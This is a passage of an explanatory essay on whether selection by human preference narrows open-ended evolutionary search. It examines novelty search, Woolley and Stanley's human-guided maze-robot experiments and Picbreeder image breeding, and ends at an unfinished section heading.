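# Does steering by human preference narrow open-ended exploration toward the familiar and pleasing?

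## What steering and narrowing mean in open-ended search

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that find designs by breeding them. A program starts with a set of candidates, usually random ones, makes altered copies of them, keeps some of the results and repeats the process with those. Each round is a generation. The candidates can be pictures, plant shapes, computer programs or the controllers of walking robots. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) describes the method in biological terms. The genotype is the code that the program copies and mutates, such as a list of numbers or a formula, and the phenotype is what that code produces. Selection acts on phenotypes and determines which of them leave offspring. Because variation is mostly random, any direction in the process comes from selection.

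In most engineering work, the standard for selection is a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate by how close it comes to an objective, or target, that the programmer fixed in advance. Sims had no formula for a good-looking picture, so he let a human viewer choose. This method, in which a person picks the parents of the next generation, is called interactive evolution. Takagi (2002), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, dates the research from a 1986 program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that bred branching, insect-like figures. Takagi surveys about 250 papers that followed, on subjects from music to the fitting of hearing aids.

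Open-ended search is a process meant to keep producing new and interesting things without a final target. Natural evolution is the usual example. Researchers do not agree on an exact definition. Many artificial life researchers require the prolonged production of adaptive traits, while Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, require only the continual production of novelty. Both are hard to achieve. Lehman and Stanley describe how Tierra, a simulated world in which self-copying programs compete for the resources of a virtual computer, produced parasites and then immunity to parasites, but it and similar worlds had difficulty continuing to produce anything new.

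People can steer an open-ended search by choosing what they like. The main reason to fear that this will stop the search from finding new things is an argument about objectives, but it isn't obvious how far that argument applies.

### Deception and the stepping-stone argument

A stepping stone is an intermediate form that a later discovery is built from, whether or not it resembles that discovery. Deception occurs when a score rewards steps that lead away from the goal and penalises steps that lead to it. Lehman and Stanley illustrate this with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around two fingers when the wearer pulls them apart. Pulling looks like progress, but the wearer has to start by pushing the fingers further in to get free.

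In a numerical example, a search starts at A in a row of six points and can move only between neighbours.

| Point | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

From A, which scores 3, the search moves to B, which scores 5. B's other neighbour, C, scores 4, so a search that accepts only improvements stops at B. Forcing it to keep moving does not help. It would step from B to C, the better neighbour, and then back to B, because B's 5 is higher than D's 2. It can alternate between B and C forever without getting near F, which has the highest score in the row. The only path to F goes through C and D, and D has the lowest score.

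Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, put the argument in its most general form. Laid out step by step, it runs roughly like this:

1. A search can build only on what it keeps. A discarded candidate leaves no descendants.
2. Complex results lie many small variations away from any starting point, so a search reaches them only by way of stepping stones.
3. Stepping stones often do not resemble what they lead to, and the more ambitious the result, the weaker the resemblance. (Humans descend from flatworms and look nothing like them.)
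4. A score for closeness to the result therefore puts many of the necessary stepping stones low in the ranking, and selection discards them.
5. Nobody can list the necessary stepping stones beforehand, so nobody can mend the score by adding rewards for them.

A search that selects for closeness to an ambitious objective will usually stall before reaching it, while a search that keeps many different forms, for whatever reason, is more likely to find something remarkable.

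They add that a single fixed goal creates a dilemma for open-ended search in particular. If the goal is deceptive, the search gets stuck, and if it isn't, the search reaches the goal and ends.

The second half of the conclusion does not follow from the premises, which show only how an objective can fail. It needs evidence that keeping unlike forms does better, and for this Lehman and Stanley built novelty search, which is evolution that rewards candidates for behaving differently from those already seen. The program describes each candidate's behaviour as a point in a "behaviour space" (for a robot in a maze, simply the place where it ends up) and gives candidate $x$ the score

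$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of $x$ among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates, and dist is a measure of difference that the programmer chooses. The novelty score is a candidate's average distance from the $k$ behaviours most like its own. A candidate that scores above a threshold $\rho_{\min}$ joins the archive.

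We can number the points in the row above 1 to 6, treat position as the behaviour and set $k=2$. The search is at B, and the archive holds A and B. Returning to A would earn a novelty score of 0.5, because A is at distances 0 and 1 from the two archived points. C is at distances 1 and 2, so it earns 1.5. The search therefore moves to C without using the scores in the table, and the same arithmetic takes it through D and E to F. A second visit to C would earn only 0.5. This is why Lehman and Stanley dispute the claim that novelty is just another objective. An objective describes where the search should go, whereas a novelty score depends on where the search has already been and changes with every step.

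The row favors the method because it has only one unexplored direction. But in a maze with dead ends near the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while a search scored on closeness to the goal succeeded in 3.

One weakness in the argument is its working definition of deception. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to reach the objective in a reasonable time. Taken strictly, that makes "the search failed because of deception" close to a tautology. The claim is informative only where someone can identify forms that the search discarded for their low scores but needed to reach the solution.

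The other is the phrase "a score" in premise 4. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, link deception to evolution driven by a single fitness objective. *Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) tested what happens when there are many. One task was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight visits all 64 squares exactly once. A path that covers 63 squares may have almost nothing in common with one that covers 64, so the total count is deceptive. Boldi and colleagues divided the board into 4, 16 or 64 regions and counted the squares visited in each. They then chose parents by lexicase selection, which puts these sub-scores in a random order, keeps only the candidates that do best on the first, then the best of those on the second, and so on. A new order is used for each choice, so a path that is poor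 overall but excellent in one region can become a parent. With 16 or 64 sub-scores, and no reward for variety, this method found longer tours than MAP-Elites, a standard algorithm that deliberately keeps the best candidate of every behavioural type. Methods like MAP-Elites generally explored better on tasks where the aim was to spread over the whole space and nothing was deceptive. Premise 4 therefore holds for a single score but becomes weaker as more scores are used.

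Liking is not part of this argument. It counts against human preference only if people find the necessary stepping stones unappealing and would discard them, and Lehman and Stanley do not hold this view. They present Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed pictures they find attractive, as a search without an objective, driven only by many individual tastes. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley describes breeding an alien face to get more alien faces when its eyes slid down and became the wheels of a car. He would never have picked the face while looking for a car. He adds that he would not have bred the face himself, so someone with different taste had to do it first.

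### Three kinds of steering

"Steering by preference" has at least three meanings, which would explain how human choice can support both sides of the argument.

People can set a fixed target, such as a picture they like or a spot they want a robot to reach, and the program scores every candidate by its distance from that target. The stepping-stone argument applies fully here. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley ask whether merely setting an objective has a hidden drawback. The best-known evidence comes from Picbreeder, where users bred an image of a skull in 74 generations, and 20 automated runs of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it.

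Ranking by taste scores results as better or worse without setting an end point. In *Modelling human preference in evolutionary art*, researchers observed which images people selected, extracted a set of aesthetic measures from those selections, and proposed using the measures to drive evolution with no person present. A reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to predict which output people prefer, also ranks by taste. Such a ranking has peaks, and a peak can trap a search just as a target can. If the numbers in the row of six points stood for how much people like each form, a search guided by them would stall at B as before.

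In the third kind, a person chooses among varied candidates by a criterion that can change, picking whatever seems worth pursuing now. At B this person may grow bored and pick C, even though C was worse by the earlier criterion. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2012) regard this freedom as the main benefit of involving a human, who can notice something unforeseen and follow it.

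The software does not determine which kind is in use. In Takagi's account of interactive evolution, the user has a goal in mind and rates each output by how far it is from that goal. This is much closer to a fixed target, though the goal is often loose, such as a mood for next year's car that many designs would satisfy. Takagi knows that ratings of the same picture drift over time, but he treats the drift as noise that, according to the simulations he cites, hardly disturbs the search. Woolley and Stanley, however, see changes in what the user wants as the source of discoveries.

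### What gets narrower, and what gets lost

Sims showed his users 20 to 40 pictures at a time and bred the next screen from only the one or two they chose, so each line of descent narrowed sharply and by design. Whether the whole collection narrows depends on what happens to the other pictures and on how many other people are choosing. A Picbreeder visitor narrows just as sharply, picking from 15 images at each step, but a finished picture goes on the public site, where any other visitor can branch from it. By Stanley's count, over a thousand users had left almost 10,000 images there. Many narrow lines can make a varied collection if people's preferences differ, but if everyone likes the same thing, the pictures will be much alike.

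Some narrowing is also useful. Stanley calls the space of possible Picbreeder images desolate because nearly every random genotype produces much the same dull picture, so excluding those images is no loss. Novelty search also needs limits. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from their maze, robots could wander into empty space, where every new location counted as novel, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Search by closeness to the goal solved it in 2. One remedy they propose is a minimal criterion, a requirement that every candidate must meet, with no ranking among those that do. They also concede that a program can keep finding new end points in a maze forever without producing anything a person would care about. Human judgement might help by selecting for what people care about.

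Junk and future parents look alike at the moment of selection. C scores below B whether the row continues to F or ends at D. Researchers can tell them apart only by what happens later, and only if they kept the rejected forms or reran the search without the judge. Many studies did neither, so they can show that variety fell but not that anything of value was lost.

### Five questions for any steered search

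Human choice can narrow a search or widen it, depending on the details of the case. Five of these details matter most.

1. **Who judges?** It may be one person, a crowd, or a formula or model fitted to people's past choices. People tire: Takagi puts the limit at 10 or 20 generations in a sitting. A model can judge for as long as the computer runs, so any bias in it has far longer to act.

2. **How many tastes are at work?** With one taste, a form that displeases is gone. With several, a form that bores one person may become another's starting point, as the alien face did. The knight's tour result points the same way, though sub-scores cut from a single task are only a rough stand-in for people who disagree.

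3. **Can the criterion move?** Suga, Ogata and Sugano (2008), in *Human-Adaptive Robot Interaction Using Interactive EC with Human-Machine Hybrid Evaluation*, found in experiments that users' preferences change easily in the course of an interaction. A scale derived from earlier choices stays where it was until somebody refits it.

4. **Does the search keep what the judges reject?** In Sims (1993), in *Genetic Images*, an installation where visitors voted by where they stood, the computer removed unselected pictures and filled their places with offspring of the survivors. At the other extreme is Go-Explore, a game-playing program that *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes: it stores interestingly different situations in an archive, returns to them and explores onward from there. An archive that serves only as a record is a weaker thing. Boldi and colleagues kept one for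 their lexicase runs purely to compute statistics, and no parent ever came out of it.

5. **How did the researchers measure narrowing, and over what?** MAP-Elites divides behaviour space into cells and keeps the best candidate found for each. Coverage, which is how much of the space of possible results the kept results span, is then the percentage of cells that are full, and the "QD-score" is the sum of the scores in them. Both depend on how somebody drew the cells. In the knight's tour experiment the cells were the squares on which the knight's path could end, every algorithm filled all of them, and Boldi and colleagues left coverage out of their results because it could not tell the methods apart.

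## Robots in deceptive mazes: what happened when people chose the parents

Researchers later compared human choice directly with automated search in the maze where novelty search had succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. Because the maze has a known exit, they could count how many robots each method tried before one reached it, and they could map where each method searched. Picbreeder has no correct picture to find, so researchers can't measure how quickly its visitors succeed.

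### Why closeness to the goal traps the robot

A simulated robot starts at one point on a flat map and has a limited time to reach a goal at another. It senses only the distance to the nearest wall in six directions, using rangefinders, and the direction of the goal, using four sensors that act as a compass. A small neural network converts these readings into two outputs, one that turns the robot and one that drives it forwards or backwards.

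Evolution changes the network that controls the robot. Lehman and Stanley used NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which starts with very simple networks and lets them grow, so offspring have slightly different connection strengths and occasionally an extra connection or node. The route is easy to trace on paper, but it is hard to find a network whose reactions to nearby walls carry the robot along it.

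Goal-based search scores a robot by where it stops:

$$f = b_f - d_g$$

Here $d_g$ is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal, and $b_f$ is a constant that keeps every score positive. The mazes have dead ends that run close to the goal. Because the distance ignores walls, a robot that stops in one of these dead ends outscores a robot that gets partway along the true route, which passes through places further from the goal. The dead-end robot is therefore the one that reproduces, and most of its offspring end up in the same dead end.

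Goal-based search always solved Lehman and Stanley's medium maze, the easier of the two, but it needed an average of 56,334 evaluations (one robot trial each), compared with 18,274 for novelty search. On the hard maze, it succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, no better than a control that picked parents at random, which succeeded in 4.

In another variant, Lehman and Stanley rewarded robots for stopping at an unusual distance from the goal instead of in an unusual place. This method solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. It treats all points equally far from the goal as the same, so a robot that enters a new passage gets no reward if an earlier robot got stuck in a dead end at the same distance.

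Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search on 360 randomly generated mazes, and it solved significantly more of them than goal-based or random selection did. But every method did worse as the shortest route got longer, and none could reliably solve more than a few mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 squares.

An obvious remedy is to mix the goal score, or fitness, back in, so that the search prefers candidates that are both new and good. Meyerson and Miikkulainen give a small example of how that can go wrong. Four candidates have behaviours at 0, 10, 11 and 21 on a line and fitness scores of 0, 11, 10 and 0, and the program must delete one. It measures novelty as the average distance to the two nearest neighbours, rescales novelty and fitness to run from 0 to 1, and adds them. The candidate at 11 has the lowest total, 0.91, and should be deleted, because the candidate at 10 is almost the same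 and slightly fitter. If the last candidate is at 22 instead of 21, the total for the candidate at 11 rises to 0.99 and the total for the candidate at 0 falls to 0.83, so the program deletes the only candidate at that end of the line. If that candidate was a stepping stone, the search has lost its route because a candidate at the other end moved by one unit.

### Letting a person choose

Woolley and Stanley also objected that the mixture brings a deceptive score back into the search. They had a person focus the search instead. In their program, the user sees 12 robots, each drawn as a trail across the map of the maze, selects the ones that seem worth breeding, and then presses one of three buttons.

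*Step* is ordinary interactive evolution, and fills the next screen with direct offspring of the selected robots. *Novelty* makes 250 variations of the selected robots and runs novelty search on them in the background until it has at least 12 that differ enough from everything seen so far in the session. These fill the next screen, with the most unusual first. *Optimize* runs goal-based search from the selected robots until a robot reaches the goal or the user stops the search. The program keeps an archive only to measure novelty. The user breeds from the robots on the screen, and normally can't go back to a rejected one.

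Six people each evolved five solutions to the medium maze and five to the hard one, for 30 runs per maze. All six were familiar with evolutionary algorithms and novelty search, and none was an author of the paper. Users who felt stuck could start again, but the evaluations they had already used still counted. Woolley and Stanley reran the automated methods 30 times in the same software. A robot succeeded if it stopped within five units of the goal (the medium maze measures 293 by 134 units).

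They added a control for the obvious complaint that users could see the way through. In this waypoint search, an automated program gets the route as part of its score. Woolley and Stanley placed markers, which the robot cannot sense, along the true path and scored each robot by

$$f = n + (1 - d)$$

where $n$ is the number of markers it has reached and $d$ is its remaining distance to the next one, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A robot that has passed three markers and has 40 per cent of the next gap left to cover scores 3.6. Driving into a dead end no longer pays.

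A later version of the study, *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration* (Woolley and Stanley, 2014), added another control in which five people made six runs each on both mazes without the *Novelty* button. The table gives the mean number of evaluations per solution, with the standard deviation in brackets, and the mean number of hidden nodes, the units that evolution adds between a network's inputs and outputs.

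| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hidden nodes, medium / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with novelty search | 6,729 (8,068) | 7,481 (6,610) | 0.23 / 0.5 |
| People without novelty search | 12,741 (12,792) | 24,447 (26,691) | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 (10,157) | 33,320 (20,949) | 3.2 / 3.3 |
| Waypoint search | 22,594 (11,982) | 26,954 (18,464) | 3.0 / 3.5 |
| Goal-based search | 55,066 (47,339) | solved in 4 of 30 runs | 2.9 / not reported |

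When human choice was combined with novelty search, robots escaped the medium maze after about a third as many evaluations as novelty search needed alone, and the hard maze after less than a quarter as many. On the medium maze, however, the standard deviation is larger than the mean, so a few runs must have taken far longer than the rest. The significance tests also treat 30 runs by six people as 30 independent results. Neither point is likely to overturn the combined method's advantage over the automated ones, because the gaps are so wide.

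Users needed an average of only 30.1 decisions per run on the medium maze and 32.0 on the hard one. If each screen held the standard 12 robots, they looked at about 360 robots in a medium-maze run, roughly 5 per cent of those evaluated. Both averages exceed Takagi's limit for one sitting, but each choice took only about ten seconds, including computing time.

The whole process averaged 294 seconds on the medium maze and 402 on the hard one. Novelty search alone took 2.8 and 3.5 times as long, and waypoint search took 2.0 and 2.5 times as long. Woolley and Stanley claim in their introduction that the method is eight to ten times faster in clock time, but that matches only the comparison with goal-based search on the medium maze, where it was 9.1 times faster. A faster computer would shorten the automated runs but not the user's thinking time, so the evaluation counts are the more reliable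 result.

The networks were also much smaller, with an average of 0.23 hidden nodes. Over 30 solutions that is about seven nodes in total, so at least 23 of the networks had none, which is how every network starts. Woolley and Stanley take this as a sign that human decisions improve the direction of the search. The shorter runs may be part of the explanation, since NEAT adds a node to about one offspring in twenty and had fewer chances to do so. A robot could still get through these mazes with a network about as simple as the ones evolution began with. The automated searches missed such networks and found larger ones, so the difficulty lay in choosing which simple robots to keep rather than in building complicated ones.

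### Where people looked

Woolley and Stanley plotted the final position of every robot in a typical run of each method. Robots from goal-based search piled up in the dead ends, while those from novelty search spread fairly evenly through the maze. When people steered the search, far fewer robots finished in the dead ends, fewer even than in waypoint search. Tight clusters formed at the junctions, where users were apparently trying to get a robot that could turn the corner into the next chamber.

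People narrowed the search by any ordinary measure of coverage, abandoning whole regions that novelty search went on filling. This helped because they mostly discarded robots in dead ends and kept those at junctions. A robot in a dead end near the goal scores well on closeness but has no way forward, while a robot at a junction may score poorly but is one turn away from a new part of the maze. Goal-based search keeps the first and discards the second. Novelty search keeps both, which is safe but takes more computation.

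The plots are weaker evidence than the evaluation counts. Each shows a single run that Woolley and Stanley chose as typical, and Woolley and Stanley do not report what share of robots ended in dead ends. A run of 7,000 evaluations also leaves fewer dots everywhere than a run of 33,000, so the dead ends would look somewhat emptier even if users had not avoided them. The clusters at the junctions are stronger evidence, since a shorter run would not produce them by itself.

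### The view from above

Unlike the robots and most of the automated methods, the users saw the maze from above and knew where the exit was. If that explains the result, we can infer little from it about searches in which nobody has a map.

Woolley and Stanley reply that the path through the maze differs from the path through the search space. A robot can get a long way down the correct corridor and still be useless as a parent, because no small change to its network will take it further. Users also noticed features of a trail unrelated to the route, such as how smooth it was or whether the robot looped or doubled back before carrying on. Writing those warning signs into a score would be difficult and would probably take longer than having users steer around them. Woolley and Stanley also point to the waypoint search, which had the route built into its score and still needed 3.4 times as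 many evaluations as people did on the medium maze and 3.6 times as many on the hard one. Users without the *Novelty* button saw the same map and were also slower.

This reply answers the simplest form of the complaint, because a score based on knowledge of the route did not reproduce the human advantage. The score got goal-based search past the dead ends of the hard maze, but only brought it to about the level of novelty search.

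However, the waypoint score is a poor measure of what a user knew, because it reduces each trial to one number. The user saw a dozen complete trails side by side, with the walls visible, and could decide at any moment that some other feature mattered more. How users interpreted loops and corners may well have depended on the map, since a cluster of trails means something different beside an opening than in a closed corner. Neither experiment tested this directly by hiding the walls and showing only the trails. The evidence therefore supports a claim about people who can see the layout of the problem and judge each candidate against it, but it does not separate the effect of their judgement from the effect of seeing the layout.

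Woolley and Stanley think the view has equivalents in other tasks. When evolving a robot to walk on two legs, they say, a person can see that a certain swing of the legs is promising even though the robot falls over, but would struggle to express why in a formula. They accept that only further experiments can settle how often people have this kind of insight.

The users also knew what success was. Woolley and Stanley describe them as selecting whatever was interesting, with no explicit objective guiding the search, but each user had agreed to produce solutions to a maze, and the program highlighted a robot that reached the goal. The program had no fixed rule for measuring distance from that goal, except when someone pressed *Optimize*. This makes the maze an awkward case for the stepping-stone argument, in which having a target and scoring by resemblance to it are nearly the same thing, because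 a person can want to reach the exit and still breed from a robot that is heading away from it.

It also means that the experiment doesn't test what people find pleasing. Nobody picked a trail because it was pretty, and a user whose choices led nowhere would have found out within minutes.

### How much of the variety came from the people

Users pressed *Novelty* more than any other button, for 47.8 per cent of their choices on the medium maze and 58.9 per cent on the hard one. They tended to use it early and save *Optimize* for the end, when a robot was close enough to the exit for the goal score to be reliable. These choices reflect expertise, since the six users understood why goal-based search fails in a deceptive maze. A newcomer who pressed *Optimize* on the first screen might have sent the search into a dead end.

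In the control group, people had no *Novelty* button and could choose only from direct offspring. They needed 12,741 evaluations on the medium maze, still far fewer than novelty search alone. On the hard maze they needed 24,447, against 33,320 for novelty search alone, but the spread in both groups is so large that this difference could easily be chance. Working without the button also took users much more effort. They made about 149 choices per solution on the medium maze and about 1,180 on the hard one, 96 per cent of which were single steps. Many could not finish in one sitting, so Woolley and Stanley report no clock times for this group.

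A robot's direct offspring mostly behave much like it, so a user who can choose only among them can reject bad directions but has to wait for a good one to appear. *Novelty* searched more widely and returned a set of dissimilar robots. Woolley and Stanley write that one of its purposes is to "push the human out of his or her comfort zone".

How much novelty search contributed is less certain than Woolley and Stanley suggest. The control group lacked the *Novelty* button, but its *Step* button also changed connection strengths by a setting eight times as large as the one used when *Novelty* was available, which was kept small to allow fine adjustment. Offspring in the control therefore resembled their parents less, which may have made a promising robot harder to improve. Woolley and Stanley also report the same very small p-values for this comparison as for the others (below one in a million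 on the medium maze and one in 100,000 on the hard one), but their published means and spreads give p-values of roughly 0.03 and 0.002. The advantage of adding novelty search is probably real, and clearer on the hard maze, but much less certain than the advantage over the automated methods.

Woolley (2012) reports in *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors* that the same combination also sped up the evolution of controllers for a simulated octopus arm, which is far more complicated to control than a robot with two outputs. This is some evidence that the method does not depend on mazes. But the arm's task is to reach a target, so, as in a maze, the user can see both the goal and how each attempt falls short of it.

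## Picbreeder: images bred by taste that could not be bred as targets

In the maze experiments, every user knew where the exit was, but visitors to Picbreeder had no target and bred pictures they liked. Researchers later set some of those pictures as targets for the algorithm that had produced them.

### How people bred the pictures

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes the website of the same name, which opened in August 2007. A visitor sees 15 small pictures and selects one to 14 of them. The program mates and mutates the selected pictures to produce 15 new ones. The visitor repeats this until a picture seems worth keeping, then publishes it. An advanced mode lets the visitor return to an earlier screen, ask for a fresh set of offspring or change the size of the mutations.

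A small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, generates each picture. For each pixel, the network takes the coordinates $x$ and $y$ and the distance $d$ from the centre, and returns a colour. Its nodes apply simple functions such as a sine wave or a Gaussian (a bell curve), and these determine which patterns are easy to draw. A bell curve has the same value at $x=-0.5$ as at $x=0.5$, so a single node can make the left half of a picture mirror the right. A sine wave repeats, so a single node can draw a row of stripes. The networks evolve by NEAT, the method that also bred the maze robots.

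This favours orderly pictures, but not interesting ones. Secretan and colleagues checked this by breeding pictures with a random choice at every step, for about as many generations as users took. The samples they print have more structure than random pixels but don't look like anything familiar. They are only a handful of pictures, not a measurement, but they suggest that the faces and landscapes on the site came from people's choices.

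Visitors can also branch from a published picture, which saves a lot of breeding. One user needed 40 generations to get a landscape from a random start. Branching from that picture gave another landscape in 14, because the shoreline and skyline were already there.

Secretan and colleagues contrast Picbreeder with the Living Image Project, an earlier website that evolved pictures with the same kind of network but had all visitors vote on one shared population. Each generation took 300 votes, so after 14 months and 8,346 votes it had completed 25 generations. Visitors with different tastes also cancelled out each other's votes. On Picbreeder, two people who disagree about a picture can each evolve it in their own direction, and the site keeps both results.

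### What users liked and what they built on

By August 2010 the site held over 7,500 published pictures, made with more than 155,000 selections, and 88 per cent of the pictures branched from another picture. The average session lasted about 20 generations, but the average picture had 151 generations of breeding behind it, spread over almost ten earlier sessions. That number of generations is far beyond Takagi's limit for one sitting.

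Users could also rate pictures. Secretan and colleagues call a picture top-rated if it has at least three ratings averaging 3.0 or more, and 763 pictures qualified. Each had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, about four times the 0.09 for pictures in general, and Secretan and colleagues take this to justify promoting the best-liked pictures. But about four times as many users also branched from each top-rated picture, an average of 1.09 against 0.27 for pictures in general. The front page displayed top-rated pictures, so they may have had more top-rated children simply because more people bred from them.

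The same figures matter more for the stepping-stone argument when traced from child to parent. If the 763 top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children each, about 280 of them had a top-rated parent and about 480 did not. Some of the 480 must have been started from scratch, but probably more than half of all the top-rated pictures descended directly from pictures outside the group. If the site had kept only its top-rated pictures, those lines would have ended. Secretan and colleagues draw the same lesson and recommend keeping everything. The front page also showed eight random pictures on each visit to give neglected ones a chance.

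The average picture received only 1.37 ratings, so most could not have qualified however much people liked them. The good pictures therefore did not necessarily come from disliked parents. The parents had the approval of the person who published them and the person who branched from them, but not the approval of several people.

Further breeding did not reliably make pictures more popular. The correlation between a picture's rating and the number of generations it had been bred for was only 0.088, and the correlations with the size of its network were barely higher.

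The collection also reflected fewer people's tastes than one might expect from the site's traffic. Picbreeder had received more than 85,000 visits but had only about 500 registered users. One of them published over 2,500 pictures, about a third of the collection, and the ten most prolific published more than half of the top-rated ones. Secretan and colleagues contributed 827 pictures themselves.

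The ten labels that users most often attached to their pictures were "Face", "Eye", "Alien", "Creature", "Fish", "Bird", "Cool Pattern", "Dog", "Animal" and "Ghost". All but "Cool Pattern" name a being or part of one, so users seem to have been drawn to familiar things. But these ten labels cover only 14 per cent of the pictures, and Secretan and colleagues did not measure how much of the space of possible images users explored.

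### The same pictures as targets

Woolley and Stanley chose six grey-scale pictures that Picbreeder users had published and tried to breed them again automatically. They kept Picbreeder's network type, its mutation code and most of its settings, but replaced the user's choices with a score for resemblance to the target picture. They also increased the population from 15 to 150 and ran 20 attempts per target, each lasting up to 30,000 generations.

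The score compares the grey value of each pixel in a 128-by-128 grid, and the differences between neighbouring pixels, with those of the target. For a candidate's value $c$ and the target's value $t$, the penalty is

$$d(c,t) = 1 - e^{-5|c-t|}$$

The program averages these penalties over all the values to get an error, $\mathrm{err}$, and gives the picture a fitness of

$$f = 1 - \mathrm{err}^2$$

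A perfect copy scores 1, and Woolley and Stanley counted a run as successful if it scored above 0.75.

| Target | Picbreeder: generations | Picbreeder: functions / connections | Automated: successful runs | Automated: generations | Automated: functions / connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 6 / 5 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 19.5 / 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 / 7 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 20.3 / 26.4 |
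| Eye | 12 | 10 / 16 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 18 / 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 9 / 12 | none | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 25 / 75 | none | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 23 / 57 | none | – | – |

The automated figures are averages over the successful runs. "Functions" are the nodes of the network.

A single automated run produced 4.5 million pictures (150 in each of 30,000 generations), while users saw about 1,100 over the 74 generations that led to the Skull. Woolley and Stanley argue that this rules out the usual explanations for the automated search's failure, since NEAT and CPPNs are the only methods that had ever produced the Skull, and a short path to it exists.

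The score did not help because a search for skulls would not have favored the Skull's ancestors, which include pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept those pictures because they found them appealing.

Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to match the Warp, Butterfly and Skull to the greater complexity of these pictures. That fits the Butterfly and the Skull, but not the Warp, which a user bred in five generations and whose original network is smaller than the Eye's. The size of the network needed to draw the Warp therefore doesn't explain why it was hard to match.

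### Two routes to the Eye

Woolley and Stanley compare two lineages that led to the Eye. In the original, one user working alone with no particular aim started from a random picture and published the Eye at generation 12. For about the first seven generations, the pictures looked nothing like an eye. In the only automated run that succeeded, the ancestors looked like the target early on, and the search then took thousands of generations to refine the likeness.

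They think this explains why the automated networks were so large. Even the successful copies of the Simple and Crescent pictures had about three times as many functions and four to five times as many connections as the originals. A score for resemblance rewards any change that brings part of the picture closer to the target, and the easiest such change is often a little extra structure that fixes only that part, so the network accumulates local fixes. A user who picks a symmetrical blob because it looks nice unintentionally keeps a rule (left mirrors right) that all its descendants can build on.

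The sizes are weaker evidence for this than they look. Woolley and Stanley print the best network from ten of the 20 runs for each target, and all of these have between 15 and 34 connections, whether the original had 5 or 75. For the Butterfly and the Skull, the automated networks were about half the size of the originals or smaller. If the target makes so little difference, the size may mostly reflect how NEAT adds and removes structure over a long run. The automated networks for the simple pictures are larger than the originals, but that alone does not show that they grew by patching. The Eye's two lineages are better evidence for that, although there is only one of each kind.

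### Was the score to blame?

Woolley and Stanley's result could reflect a poor measure of how closely two pictures match. They tested their matching score by giving the program the correct wiring for the Simple picture, leaving only five connection strengths to find, and 19 of 20 runs succeeded. The score can therefore guide a search in an easy case, but this is weak evidence that it can guide one toward a harder picture such as a skull.

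The scoring formula gives a search little guidance early on, when most of the picture is wrong. If the values run from 0 to 1, a pixel that is off by 0.5 already gets 92 per cent of the maximum penalty, so the score barely distinguishes a half-wrong pixel from a completely wrong one. The threshold for success is also unclear. Woolley and Stanley say that 0.75 corresponds to an average error of 5.75 per cent, but this is true only if the error is not squared. With the formula as published, a picture that was off by nearly 14 per cent everywhere would pass. The failed runs would then have missed an easier target than the paper reports, and the successful ones could have been less accurate.

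Woolley and Stanley reply that improving the score would make things worse. The early ancestors of the Eye do not look like an eye, so a more accurate measure of resemblance would penalise them more heavily.

Dean and Cheney, in *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, tested something close to this. Their score compares pictures using a trained image-recognition network, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. They tried to reproduce five pictures, four of them from Picbreeder, and averaged their results over 40 trials. With a pixel score, ordinary NEAT produced simple, blurry pictures. With the perceptual score, it usually found the right general shape but not the detail, and reached a similarity of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match. The better score therefore helped a little, contrary to Woolley and Stanley's prediction, but did not solve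 the problem.

The larger gains came from changing how the search worked. Dean and Cheney let evolution change the wiring and tuned the connection strengths with backpropagation, which calculates how each strength should change to reduce the error. This raised the similarity to 0.62. Adding wave patterns as extra inputs, which make fine detail easier to draw, raised it to 0.71, but these inputs did not help without backpropagation. The best versions matched the shapes and some of the details but were not exact copies.

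### Targets chosen after the fact

A more serious objection is that the targets were pictures Picbreeder had already produced. Its users published thousands of pictures without needing any of them to be a skull, and Woolley and Stanley then ran another search to reproduce the Skull exactly. Comparing 74 generations with 30,000 therefore somewhat favors Picbreeder, whose users could have succeeded with many other pictures.

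The Simple target is a picture from the first generation, before anybody had selected anything, so human taste did not shape it. Yet six of the 20 automated runs failed to match it, and the median successful run took 965 generations. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from matching one particular picture rather than from the loss of human judgement.

Woolley and Stanley accept that NEAT found the Skull only once and say that evolving it again from scratch is virtually impossible, even for a person. But they argue that the real achievement is the steady supply of interesting pictures, including a dolphin, a car, a pig and a candle. They add that natural evolution never produced the same organism twice in separate lineages either.

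This is a fair reply, but it changes the claim. If every selection showed 15 new images, the community saw about 2.3 million in three years, roughly half as many as one automated run generated, and found thousands worth publishing. This shows that choosing by taste is an efficient way to find something people like, but not that it is a good way to find a particular image. The automated runs show that a score for resemblance can be a poor guide even when the target is known to be a few dozen steps away.

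### Keeping more, or searching differently

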